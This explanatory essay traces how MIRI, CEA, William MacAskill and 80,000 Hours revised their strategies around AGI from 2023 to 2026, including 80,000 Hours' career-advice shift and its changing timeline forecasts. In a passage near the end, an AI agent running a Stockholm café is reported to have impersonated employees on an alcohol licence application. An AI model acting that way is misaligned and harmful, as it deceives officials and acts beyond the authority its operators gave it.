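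Lisa Thiergart of MIRI published a dissent with the update. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to a policy push in the short term, but thought its greater strength was research. She wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. Over the next one to three years, she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from regulation.

If governments would not agree to a halt yet, MIRI wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. Muehlhauser at Open Philanthropy had also cared most about being able to slow AI in the future.

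MIRI did not want a permanent halt, and considered a future without superintelligence an enormous tragedy. But Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity should first make people more intelligent, for example by copying human minds onto computers, and let those people solve alignment. One reader objected that this technology was many decades away, in which case the halt would also have to last for decades.

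### MIRI's book and treaty work

MIRI expanded its communications team in 2024 and started a technical governance program. According to its end-of-year update for 2024, MIRI had enough reserves to cover about two years of spending. According to MIRI's timeline of its work, the governance team published a research agenda for the off switch in 2025 and drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence.

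That September, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to rally decision-makers and ordinary people. MIRI's 2025 fundraising appeal summarized their case that the default outcome is lethal, but that nobody has built superintelligence yet and people can still prevent it. In a discussion of the appeal, MIRI conceded that its record was a poor guide to its next projects, because it planned to try things it had never done before, and offered the book as the nearest comparison. A book can show that MIRI is able to reach the public, but it is little evidence of whether MIRI can influence governments.

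MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and analysis. It also described a paper on how the world could respond to AI that may soon surpass people. Of the scenarios in the paper, only a global halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. This conclusion depends on MIRI's pessimism about alignment. Someone who expects companies to solve alignment would find more of the scenarios tolerable.

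MIRI also wrote a sample treaty to demonstrate that a halt is possible. The text can show how a halt would work, but not that rival countries would sign it. An October 2026 memo, which MIRI lists among its updates, partly addresses that doubt by collecting Chinese statements since 2017 in favor of global AI governance, though a government could support such governance without agreeing to a halt.

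### CEA keeps many causes

When CEA looked for a new chief executive after FTX's collapse, its board was open to a different direction. Zachary Robinson (2024) chose to keep the existing one, as he announced in *CEA will continue to take a "principles-first" approach to EA*. He named four principles: caring more about larger benefits than smaller ones, looking for the truth instead of defending one's own ideas, helping those in need without favoring people close to oneself, and accepting that limited time and money force choices.

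Robinson argued that these principles attract people whom a campaign for one cause would miss. He had been one of them. For years a friend tried and failed to interest him in AI safety, which Robinson regarded as a delusion of privileged people in technology. He joined Open Philanthropy because he wanted to help others as much as he could, and came to take AI risk seriously only after many hours talking with people who shared his principles. He acknowledged that others might respond to a specific cause and find the abstract arguments off-putting.

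He also thought that a community built on principles could move to new problems, as it had when it took up AI and pandemics early. A group concerned only with AI safety might be slow to notice, say, that AI systems could have feelings. People in different causes could also learn from each other, as when AI safety advocates asked animal-welfare campaigners how to get companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily.

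Robinson took seriously the opposing arguments that a scandal in one cause can damage the others in a large mixed community, and that an organization with a single cause can build more expertise. He was not confident that either approach was much better, and wanted some organizations to follow each.

CEA chose to cover many causes but did not give them equal attention. At its main conferences in 2023, a third of the content on the three main stages was about questions common to all causes. Of the rest, 64% was about existential risk, 21% about global health and development, and 15% about animal welfare. Existential risk took up about 43% of the total (0.67 × 0.64). Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention.

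One reason Robinson gave was funding. Most of CEA's money came from the Open Philanthropy team that built capacity for work on catastrophic risks, and he thought it would probably be wrong to spend that money on a conference purely about animal welfare. In the comments on *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, one reader compared CEA to a "Center for Medical Studies" that gets 80% of its money from people interested only in cardiology. The reader thought such a center could do good work but should change its name. Another commenter found the four principles too vague to predict what CEA would do.

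In early 2025, *Stewardship*, by Robinson and his chief of staff, Oscar Howie, confirmed that CEA would not become "an AI org". Around the same time, 80,000 Hours decided to focus on AGI. Howie replied that CEA agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important but thought it could do the most good by increasing the number of people who put effective altruism's principles into practice.

Howie expected CEA to fill some of the gaps that 80,000 Hours might leave. But when a reader asked about career advice for people in any cause, Robinson said that CEA lacked the staff and was not the right organization to provide it at the time. He hoped that Probably Good, another career advice organization, would take on much of this work.

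CEA chose not to pursue growth in 2024. *Building sustainable momentum* (Robinson and Howie, 2026) reports that in 2025 CEA aimed to increase participation in its programs by 7.5–10% and achieved 20–25%, while its spending on comparable activities rose by only 0.4%. The participation figures count participants, so they do not show how much good those people went on to do. For 2026, CEA aimed for 10–15% growth, less than it achieved in 2025, so that it could prepare for much faster growth from 2027.

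The head of CEA's online team, who left in 2026 to join 80,000 Hours, had mixed feelings about this. *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) says that growth helps if a movement already has a healthy way of working out how to do the most good, and the manager was not convinced that effective altruism had one. CEA seemed likely to give that question more attention from 2027.

### MacAskill's third way

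In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded both CEA and 80,000 Hours, proposed a middle position. He wanted the effective altruism movement to help the whole of society through the arrival of AGI while continuing its older work. He rejected both a return to global health and animal welfare and the view that the movement had done its job by drawing attention to AI and could now fade away.

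This meant taking up problems that AI safety groups usually neglect, such as the risk that someone uses AI to seize power in a coup, what character developers should give AI systems, and whether those systems should have rights. MacAskill suggested that such subjects should make up at least 30% of the movement's teaching material and about half of its online debate. He also suggested that perhaps 15% of its members should work on them at first, rising to 30% or more.

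He agreed with CEA's emphasis on principles but worried that people used it as an excuse to keep the same list of causes. He also disagreed with prioritizing growth. Recruitment and fundraising take years to produce results, and he thought that short timelines made it more valuable to improve how the movement used the people and money it already had.

A typical member of a university group is 20 and needs about three years to start contributing to AI safety, so someone who joined in 2025 would start in 2028. On MacAskill's median timeline, that leaves only a few years of useful work before AGI, and on shorter timelines almost none. People would still be needed after AGI arrived to work on questions about AI rights or the concentration of power. He admitted that student interest in AI safety was booming and that replacing AI safety groups could waste it, so he preferred to have both kinds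 of group where possible.

MATS and similar programs trained people for AI safety, but almost no programs prepared people for the newer subjects in MacAskill's proposal, and few organizations could employ them. He expected most interested people to follow other careers until that changed. His page at Forethought, the research group he joined, lists two papers from March 2026 that develop the proposal, one on concrete projects and one on AI character.

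MacAskill conceded that his main arguments might seem very weak to anyone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely. MIRI's leaders hold that view. If misaligned AI will probably kill everyone, it makes little sense to plan the society that comes afterward.

### The reply from 80,000 Hours

Matt Reardon criticized the turn to AI for a different reason. In *The soul of EA is in trouble* (2025), he wrote that 80,000 Hours was "effectively saying the analysis is done". He feared that AI safety groups would act like politicians who compromise to gain influence and then forget what they wanted it for.

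Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website, answered that the analysis was unfinished. The organization's chief executive had recently spent several weeks comparing problems within AI, including coups, the welfare of digital minds and catastrophic misalignment. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argued that people working on AI were still "largely feeling around in the dark" and needed to keep questioning their choices. Koehler also argued that AI offers money and power, and that a community with explicit moral aims can help its members resist them. Koehler therefore wanted the website to keep teaching effective altruism's ideas and sending readers to its community. This was a personal view, although it shaped the web team's strategy.

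The reply answers only part of Reardon's criticism. Most of Koehler's examples compare one AI problem with another, but Reardon also wanted people to keep comparing AI with malaria or factory farming. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) does say that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thought the movement had already stopped questioning its approach to AI. In the comments on Koehler's essay, she called the movement's AI safety work "a talent program for Anthropic". Ben West replied that people from effective altruism made up less than 25% of typical trust and safety teams at leading AI companies, but more than 80% of the least glamorous safety projects West had worked on. Both figures are West's impressions, and they do not show where most of the movement's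 best people end up, which was Elmore's concern.

### Timelines, tractability and roles

Different AGI timelines explain little of the contrast between MIRI and CEA. MIRI's staff expected AGI fairly soon even before 2023, although GPT-4 made some of them more pessimistic. None of CEA's reasons for continuing to support many causes depended on when AGI would arrive.

MIRI disagreed with much of the AI safety field about tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort can bring. Its staff thought more alignment research would achieve very little without a halt to AI development. CEA did not need to decide whether research or a treaty had better prospects, since people who accept its principles can work on either.

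CEA and 80,000 Hours disagreed mainly about their own roles. Robinson thought CEA was unusually well suited to promoting general principles and that other organizations could specialize in AI. Thiergart made a similar argument for MIRI to remain mainly a research group. But specializing in alignment research makes sense only if it can still succeed, and most of MIRI's leaders no longer believed it could.

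Whether CEA's plan works could still depend on timelines. A student recruited in 2027, when CEA hopes to start growing faster, would begin contributing to AI safety in 2030 if they needed MacAskill's three years to become useful. That is two years before the median date in MIRI's poll.

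## 80,000 Hours' 2025 decision to focus on artificial general intelligence

On March 20, 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI. Niel Bowerman had become chief executive in January 2024. An interim chief had led the organization for most of the year before that because the previous chief executive, Howie Lempel, was running its parent charity, Effective Ventures, after FTX collapsed. 80,000 Hours (2025) later wrote that the long interim had made ambitious plans difficult.

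80,000 Hours and Bowerman (2025), in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, gave three reasons for the decision. They thought it plausible that AI companies would develop AGI by 2030, much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years earlier. Laws and norms for AGI did not exist yet, so people still had a chance to influence them. And 80,000 Hours could help more people do that.

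Bowerman defined AGI, following researchers at Google DeepMind, as a system that performs at least as well as half of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. He also thought that AI might become strategically important before it met this definition, for example by automating AI research.

As evidence for 2030, the announcement cited a forecast on the site Metaculus, Epoch AI's analysis of what might limit the growth of AI systems, and the views of people inside AI companies. The Metaculus forecast for AGI had moved from around 2056–2058 in March 2022 to 2030 by March 2025. David Mathers, a reader, objected that a system could meet the Metaculus definition by passing a few tests, such as answering exam questions and assembling a model car, without being able to replace a human worker. Bowerman agreed that it was a mediocre proxy, but he had cited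 it mainly to show how far expectations had moved.

80,000 Hours' argument was mostly about timing, and its announcement largely took for granted that AGI threatens humanity's survival. One reader, who worked on AI full-time, pointed out that timelines had become shorter but saw no obvious change in the strength of the case for that danger. An earlier arrival does not make AGI more dangerous, but it leaves people less time to prevent the harm.

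The staff described the decision as "taking a bet" and called AGI by 2030 "plausible", which is a weaker claim than "likely". In January 2026, 80,000 Hours changed "by 2030" to "within the next decade". Such a bet can be reasonable even if AGI will probably arrive later. Suppose an adviser can help someone into a job in either AI safety or pandemic prevention. The AI safety job does 10 units of good if AGI arrives by 2030 and 2 units if it does not, while the pandemic job does 3 units in either case. At a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, the AI safety job has an expected value of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4 units, which is more than the pandemic job's 3. The pandemic job becomes better only if the chance falls below 12.5%. If the AI safety job also did 3 units of good when AGI came late, it would never be the worse choice.

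### What changed and what stayed the same

AI had been first on 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016, and many staff already considered it their most important work. The organization still gave career advice, kept its old articles and podcast episodes online, and planned to keep sending new visitors to its general career guide. The decision mainly affected what it would produce next. Two weeks after the announcement, Bowerman posted tentative plans for each program.

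| Program | Before March 2025 | Plan after March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | AI and other global problems | New articles only on subjects that help AGI go well; older articles on other subjects less prominent |
| Podcast | About 40% of main episodes on AI over two years | About 80% on AI, with more staff |
| Advising | Already favored people interested in AI | A somewhat higher bar for everyone else |
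| Job board | Jobs on many problems | A higher bar for jobs unrelated to AI; more automated selection of jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare |
| Headhunting | Already concentrated on AI | The same focus, with more capacity |
| Video | A new program | Subjects relevant to AGI |

The programs differed partly because some could cover several problems at once more easily than others. A job in malaria prevention takes up little space on a job board, and the staff can rely on GiveWell to identify good employers. But a writer who works on an article about malaria has less time to write about AI.

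The podcast had to change the most. One listener argued that episodes on subjects other than AI, such as one on insect welfare, had drawn people and donations to neglected problems. The listener thought few of those people would otherwise have worked on AI, so dropping the episodes would hurt other causes a lot and do little for AI safety. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the hosts, replied that only about 12 of the 38 episodes released in 2024 had been on AI, which did not match the urgency the team felt. She was sad to make fewer episodes on other subjects but endorsed the change. Under the plan, about one in five episodes would still cover other subjects.

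By September 2025, advisers had become more selective about applications, which cut the number of calls by about 20%. They had also started to approach people who could contribute to AI safety soon. The web team had published profiles of three more AI problems: using AI to seize power, catastrophic misuse, and the gradual loss of human influence as AI takes over more of society.

### A test for new work

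To decide what to work on, the staff asked, "How much does this work help make AI go better?" rather than how closely a subject was related to AI. For example, an article on writing better chatbot prompts is entirely about AI but does almost nothing to make AGI safer. An article on defending against engineered pandemics could be very useful if AI makes such pandemics easier to cause, even though it may hardly mention AI.

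Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, were a harder case. Scientists fear that immune systems would not recognize them, and 80,000 Hours had recently added material on this danger. The subject passes the test if advanced AI could help someone create mirror bacteria, because people who know how to prevent that would be helping the transition to AGI go well. If the danger would be about the same without AI, the subject should fail. 80,000 Hours left the question open in its announcement, listing the material among its "judgement calls" and asking which updates of this kind were worth making even without a direct connection to AI. Cody Fenwick, who worked on the website, defended the material by saying that the risk seemed especially pressing, which is a reason to cover it whether or not it passes the test.

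The career guide was another borderline case. It teaches readers how to choose a problem and plan a career, and most of that advice would be the same if AI did not exist. The staff decided to go ahead with a commercial edition because the text was nearly ready and they had a book deal, so finishing it would take little time away from AI. They also expected it to bring in new readers and teach them to think about their impact, and some of those readers might later work on AI. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* for late 2025 said that Penguin Random House would publish the book in May 2026, with two new chapters on AI, one about its effects on the job market and the other about why it is society's most pressing issue.

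This reasoning could justify publishing a lot of general material, since anything that attracts talented readers may eventually lead some of them to work on AI safety. The staff admitted that they didn't know exactly where to draw the line, but they told readers not to expect new articles on subjects unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future.

### Objections and replies

In a 2024 survey of the effective altruism movement, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours had been important for getting them involved, more than chose any other factor. Romain Barbe, who managed the French translation of the 80,000 Hours career guide, had discovered the movement while looking for advice on how to do good with a career, and would probably have skipped a website about AI. Barbe later came to see existential risk as a top priority and gave more money to AI than to anything else. Noah Birnbaum, an organizer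 at the University of Chicago, expected his group to stop sending new members to 80,000 Hours for advice.

Bowerman replied that the organization's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism. Chana Messinger, who had recently moved from CEA to lead the video program, called the loss of newcomers "definitely a hit" but thought it was worth it. Koehler accepted that the audience might shrink, but hoped that a more urgent message would attract older professionals. She also argued that careers differ so much in their impact that a smaller audience could still achieve more. Nobody in the discussion could estimate how many future AI safety workers the change would lose. The survey doesn't provide an estimate either, because it reached only people who had already joined and did not establish how many of them would have joined anyway.

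Several readers would have preferred a separate brand. One of them, Rockwell, wanted 80,000 Hours to keep at least a small version of its general service and launch the AI work under a new name. Newer organizations could not quickly reproduce the refinement, search rankings and trust that 80,000 Hours had built over 13 years. The staff had considered a second website, but building it would have taken a lot of work and time, and they wanted to act fast. They also thought the existing website misled its readers by failing to convey how soon AGI might arrive. Fenwick said the organization had no distinct non-AI part to split off.

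Both sides valued the existing brand's reputation. Another reader, Jason, suggested asking whether other organizations could more easily fill a gap in general career advice or in AI advice. Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers already offered advice on other problems, though on a much smaller scale. If AGI might arrive by 2030, a delay of two or three years also matters more for a new AI service than for a new general one. But 80,000 Hours' later experience with video weakens the claim that a new name would take too long to establish. Its separate YouTube channel on AI gained more than three times as many subscribers as its main channel within a few months.

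Ben Plaut, an AI safety researcher, objected to how 80,000 Hours made the decision. He argued that the organization had so much influence that its choice would probably change the whole effective altruism movement, yet it had relied on the beliefs of its own small staff. He did not want a public vote, but thought other people's views were relevant too. He also felt that the announcement treated the question of how to do the most good as settled.

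Nobody from 80,000 Hours had answered Plaut in the discussion by mid-April 2025, but earlier comments to other readers are relevant to the objection. Messinger had written that 80,000 Hours had been talking about the change for more than a year. Fenwick had written that they announced it partly so that others could assess it and adjust their own plans. Announcing a decision helps others coordinate, but it is different from consulting them beforehand. Jason had argued that an organization running a natural near-monopoly, such as the movement's online forum, has a stronger obligation to share it with the whole community. He did not think this applied to career advice, which other organizations could also offer, but he would still have liked more warning.

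Nick Laing, who worked in global health, found the announcement insensitive to people working on other causes because it barely mentioned what they would lose. Bowerman apologized. Koehler, who had reviewed the text before publication, wished it had shown more of the thought that went into the tradeoffs.

Some readers thought the change did not go far enough. Geoffrey Miller rejected the aim of making AGI "go well" because he saw no credible way to build it safely. He wanted 80,000 Hours to campaign to stop AGI development, and thought the organization had done harm by encouraging talented people to join AI companies. Koehler replied that the new strategy covered research on how to achieve a pause, but was less pessimistic than Miller about building AGI safely and more pessimistic about persuading the whole world to give up such a profitable technology.

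Håkon Harnes asked what would happen to 80,000 Hours' reputation if AI became impressive but never transformed the world. Koehler agreed that it might suffer, reducing the organization's impact, but thought the world would be safer in that case and would still be glad to have stated the staff's uncertain views honestly. Siebe Rozendal, another reader, said people rarely considered the opposite possibility, that 80,000 Hours would gain credibility for having identified the biggest problem early. AI had not stalled by late 2026, so the situation Harnes worried about had not yet arisen.

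The same possibility led a reader using the name untanglerfish to propose that 80,000 Hours commit in advance to conditions for reversing the decision. For example, it could promise to return to a broader focus if AI investment fell below a certain amount, or if models failed a particular benchmark by 2030. A public commitment would reassure people in other causes that the change was not permanent. It would also make it harder for the staff to explain away disappointing evidence later, when their jobs and reputations depended on the new strategy. Good conditions are difficult to choose, however, because investment could fall in a recession while the technology kept improving, and models might fail one benchmark but still be dangerous.

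In the announcement, 80,000 Hours' staff set a "reasonably high threshold" for changing course, but planned to identify signs that the strategy was going wrong so they could react quickly. An anonymous reader asked when they would identify these signs, whether they would publish them for feedback, and how likely they thought it was that the decision was a mistake. No one had publicly answered by mid-April 2025.

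80,000 Hours does not appear to have published any such warning signs since. Its September 2025 review left out future plans and most self-criticism to save time, and its update for late 2025 has no list of signs. In its May 2026 strategy document, 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote that its priorities and activities would change if it no longer considered AI the most pressing problem, but it set no threshold for reaching that conclusion. None of the posts it credits to its team up to November 2026 is about warning signs. The staff had promised only to identify the signs, so they may have an internal list, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether the bet is failing.

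### Growth, costs and the video program

The review by 80,000 Hours covers 2023 to mid-2025, so most of its figures describe the organization before the decision.

| | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors, full-time equivalent | 24.1 | 36.8 | +53% |
| Cost | $6.66 million | $10.38 million | +56% |
| Engagement hours | 445,955 | 578,733 | +30% |
| Advising calls | 1,423 | 1,317 | −7% |
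| Clicks on job vacancies | 431,602 | 961,519 | +123% |

Engagement hours, the time people spend with the organization's articles, podcast, videos and books, grew more slowly than its staff or budget. One reader divided total cost by engagement hours and got $14.9 per hour in 2022 and $18.0 in 2024, an increase of about a fifth. These figures overstate the cost of an hour of reading or listening, because the budget also pays for advising and the job board, and engagement hours exclude time spent on those services and most time that came from paid advertising. From 2022 to 2024, the job board's clicks more than doubled, while the staff time needed to run it fell by more than half.

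The review reported that engagement hours for 2025 were already more than double the total for 2024, mainly because of video. In mid-2024, before the announcement, 80,000 Hours had decided to start a video program. In July 2025 it launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, presented by Aric Floyd. The first film, 34 minutes long, was about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the near future in which superintelligence may lead to human extinction or an extreme concentration of power. The team chose this scenario because a good story could hold viewers who had never heard of 80,000 Hours. A second film was about how xAI's chatbot Grok came to call itself "MechaHitler".

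*Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* reports 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of watch time for the first film, and 2.7 million views and 419,000 hours for the second. The first film alone produced about 2.4 times as many hours as 80,000 Hours counted in total in 2024. Its average view lasted about nine minutes, a little over a quarter of its length.

These hours are hard to compare with the earlier ones because someone who reads a career article has usually gone looking for advice, while YouTube may show a film to anyone. The video staff thought an hour of watching might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading on the website. People spent about 157,000 hours reading the website in 2024. On the highest estimate, the first film was worth nearly three times that year's reading, and on the lowest, about 3% of it. The staff considered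 the film good value even on the lowest estimate, because it reached so many people for its cost.

80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships over two and a half years, and the results mostly met its expectations. But an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 found that the advertisements were not attracting enough promising people to justify their cost. The organization planned to cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to $1 million and put more effort into its own videos.

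A viewer who followed the link from the *AI 2027* film to 80,000 Hours' job board found that three of the top five jobs were at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The viewer wanted warnings beside these jobs, believing that safety staff at such companies had often helped them release products and appear trustworthy. Geoffrey Miller had already complained that the board also listed jobs developing AI capabilities. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied that its policy was to exclude such jobs at the leading companies and list only those that could contribute meaningfully to safety. This policy did not address the viewer's concern about the safety jobs themselves.

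Hires made through headhunting are a more direct measure of impact than viewing hours, though on a much smaller scale. 80,000 Hours paused its headhunting service in 2021 and restarted it in 2023, partly because transformative AI seemed more likely to come soon and headhunting produces results quickly. An employer describes a vacancy and receives a list of suitable people. From 2023 to mid-2025 the team made 491 searches and learned of 24 hires that its lists had helped bring about, about one for every 20 searches. There may have been more, since employers take time to hire and do not always report back.

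Automation cut the staff time for a search from 2–5 hours to as little as five minutes. By the end of 2025, however, the team was focusing on searches by people with AI assistance, because it had concluded that a few excellent lists for the best organizations were worth more than many good ones. 80,000 Hours as a whole reached 50 staff around the start of 2026, but Koehler wrote in May that a staff shortage was still one of its biggest constraints.

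### Who paid for it

Most of 80,000 Hours' money came from Open Philanthropy. In December 2023, 80,000 Hours appealed for donations to cover the last $1.2 million of its general budget for the nine months to June 2024. Open Philanthropy had already promised the other 80%. The general budget did not include marketing, which Open Philanthropy was also funding, so Open Philanthropy's share of total spending was probably higher.

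Open Philanthropy lists grants to 80,000 Hours totaling about $39.4 million, including $29.5 million between 2022 and 2025. All of them came from its capacity-building program, which was also CEA's main funder. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* reports that the organization had received about £45 million from all donors by January 2026. At $1.30 to the pound, Open Philanthropy supplied about two-thirds of that. No other named donor had given more than £1 million.

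During the 2023 appeal, one reader, noting that both 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy had become more interested in the long-run future, asked why anyone else should support 80,000 Hours if Open Philanthropy would keep it going for its own purposes. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had held that interest for several years before its first grant from Open Philanthropy. That grant came in 2017, the year after 80,000 Hours first ranked AI as the most pressing problem.

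## 80,000 Hours changes its dates but keeps its strategy, 2026

When 80,000 Hours announced its focus on AGI in March 2025, its first reason was that AI companies could plausibly develop AGI by 2030. It kept this wording on its strategy page through January 2026, then replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade". In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explained that it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible, but now thought arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely. It gave each period less than a 50% chance.

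Let p1 be the probability that AGI arrives by 2030, and p2 the probability that it arrives between 2030 and 2035. The footnote then amounts to

p1 < p2 < 0.5

These bounds rule out very little. They allow probabilities of 5% and 10%, which add up to a 15% chance of AGI by 2035, but also 35% and 45%, which add up to 80%. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 80,000 Hours thinks AGI by 2035 is likely. The 2025 announcement contained no probabilities either, so outsiders cannot work out how far the staff's views moved.

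In the earlier illustration, a job in AI safety did more good than one in pandemic prevention only if the chance of AGI by 2030 was above 12.5%. The footnote is consistent with both 5% and 35%, so an adviser could not tell from it which job to recommend.

"Within the next decade" also has no fixed end, since the end moves from 2036 for someone reading it in 2026 to 2039 for someone reading it in 2029. The rest of the argument stayed the same.

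### Why forecasts lengthened and then shortened

80,000 Hours did not explain in the footnote why its dates had moved. But Rob Wiblin, who hosts its podcast, recorded his own account of the change in mood on January 29, 2026, and published it in February. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) notes that at the start of 2025, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in July 2031, and that a year later they expected it in November 2033.

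The earlier optimism came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Developers had trained such models on mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer, and rewarded successful attempts. Many people hoped the models' skill would carry over to messier tasks, such as booking a flight or organizing an event, but during 2025 it became clear that it mostly did not.

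The gains also looked expensive to repeat. Wiblin attributed more than two-thirds of the improvement to giving models more time to think, which companies have to pay for each time someone asks a question. He thought the world had too few chips to increase thinking time by the same factor again. Reasoning training was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages and then learn only whether its final answer was right. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that this training might use computation a millionth as efficiently as training on human text.

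Some forecasters had also overlooked that AI research gets harder as researchers use up the easy improvements. Adding this to the *AI 2027* model moved its dates one to two years later.

Wiblin did not conclude that progress had stalled. An Epoch AI index that combines many tests showed the best models improving about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. He was not very confident in his explanation, since AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when the old method stopped producing gains. He would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030.

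Six months later he called this review possibly the "worst-timed thing" he had ever published. While he was finishing it, programmers were discovering they could hand whole projects to Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's new model. In August, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) covered seven newer pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Effect on Wiblin's dates | A reservation he gave |
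|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue reached a rate of $47 billion a year | Sooner | The growth figures cover only a few months |
| The length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four months | None, as he had expected this | The tasks are tidy, and AI needs to succeed only half the time |
| Anthropic's Mythos model brought six months of progress in three | Sooner | Progress then seemed to return to its old rate |
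| Claude wrote 80% of the code Anthropic adopted | Sooner | Coding is only one part of AI research |
| AI agents ran a café and a shop at a loss | Later | Most new cafés run by people fail too |
| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Unclear | OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used |
| AI stayed at about 3% of the cost of human labor as tasks got longer | Sooner | This was one analysis of one set of tasks |

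The finding on cost weakened one of his main arguments from January. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had found that models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger tasks, which would also take a person longer. So longer thinking did not show that AI was becoming uneconomical.

Anthropic's evidence that AI was speeding up its research was less conclusive than it looked. When the company picked out cases in which its researchers had gone in the wrong direction, Mythos suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had chosen well, AI suggested a better direction only 20% of the time. AI systems also judged which direction was better.

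Wiblin drew his main reason to expect AGI later from a real café in Stockholm. Andon Labs had put an AI agent in charge of the café, and the agent hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply. It also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and impersonated employees when it applied for an alcohol license. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Developers cannot easily train AI to manage a business the way they train it to code, because a manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was good. Wiblin thought AI was getting better at such messy work, but he knew of no test that could show whether its performance there was catching up with its performance on tidy tasks.

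Overall, he moved his dates about a year earlier. He could now imagine fully automated AI research in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. He still saw a real chance that it would take until the mid-2030s, partly because a company that replaced all its researchers with AI might still lack enough chips to run experiments.

80,000 Hours kept the later wording on its strategy page. This does not necessarily conflict with Wiblin's shorter dates, because he was speaking for himself and his dates were for automated AI research, which could arrive some years before AGI. But forecasts had moved both earlier and later within a year, and the organization had not changed its strategy either time.

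### What a later date should change

A date matters to career advice mainly because careers take different amounts of time to pay off. Suppose that a career path does good only if it pays off before AGI arrives. Then

share of value that survives = 1 − probability that AGI arrives first

The two sets of probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| | Earlier AGI | Later AGI |
|---|---|---|
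| Chance of AGI within 3 years | 30% | 10% |
| Chance of AGI within 10 years | 70% | 50% |
| Value that survives on a 3-year path | 70% | 90% |
| Value that survives on a 10-year path | 30% | 50% |

The 3-year path might be retraining for a job in AI policy, and the 10-year path might be a doctorate followed by a rise to a senior post. Suppose the 3-year path is worth 100 units if it pays off in time, and the 10-year path 200. The 3-year path has the higher expected value with the earlier dates (70 units against 60), but the 10-year path does with the later dates (100 against 90), so an adviser should change the recommendation.

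The quick path is better on both sets of dates if the slow path is worth 150 units, and the slow path is better on both if it is worth 300. The change of date affects the advice only if the slow path is worth between about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much as the quick one. The calculation leaves out work that stays useful after AGI, which would favor the slow path, and the extra years of work that people get by training quickly, which would favor the quick one.

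Both paths are worth more if AGI comes later, so a later date alone is not a reason to leave AI for another problem. It becomes a reason if the work can wait, or if many other people will join the field in the meantime and leave less for each newcomer to do. By May 2026, 80,000 Hours estimated that a few thousand people worked on the risks of advanced AI, compared with a few hundred in Hilton's 2022 estimate. It still considered the problem neglected, but such growth could eventually weaken the case for specializing in it.

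In an interview about his new book that month (Qureshi, 2026), Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades, and argued that not everyone should bet on the shortest timeline. A senior official can use their influence now, but a new graduate has little influence yet and may do more good by gaining experience first.

Todd took the short scenario seriously. He had been shocked that some of the forecasters he most respected gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated in 2026. But he did not think a student who could become a consultant should train as a plumber to escape automation. Office jobs still paid much more, so the student could look for one that relied on management or social skills. He also thought that people with business experience could move into AI safety within a few months, because many organizations lacked operations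 and communications staff.

In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Todd encouraged people to ask when their own impact would peak instead of when exactly AGI would arrive. He thought people would have time to prepare under all but the shortest timelines. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* also recommends building skills, on the grounds that most people are most productive between 40 and 50. A reader who was 22 in 2026 will not turn 40 until 2044. If AGI arrives before then, much of the benefit of building those skills will depend on whether they are still valuable afterward.

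An organization that advises thousands of people can recommend both quick and slow paths. Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down a date, and that this uncertainty matters even more for a whole field's mix of work than for one person's plans. A later date should then move some people from quick paths to slow ones and make students more valuable to 80,000 Hours relative to older professionals, who can often contribute sooner. In May 2026, 80,000 Hours still aimed its website mostly at the younger end of its 18–45 age range, and its advising and videos at the whole range.

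### Whether the focus on AI depended on the date

80,000 Hours used a third date in its May 2026 strategy. It wrote that AI would, "likely by 2040" and perhaps much sooner, be able to do the most economically valuable kinds of intellectual work. In a footnote, it said it had chosen a conservative date so that the document would not go out of date quickly, and asked readers not to treat 2040 as its current view.

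A single forecast could fit all three of 80,000 Hours' published statements. Someone who sees a 15% chance of AGI by 2030, 45% by 2036 and 60% by 2040 can call the first two dates plausible and the third likely. The organization's beliefs may therefore have been more stable than the changes in wording suggest, although the January footnote shows that its forecast did change somewhat.

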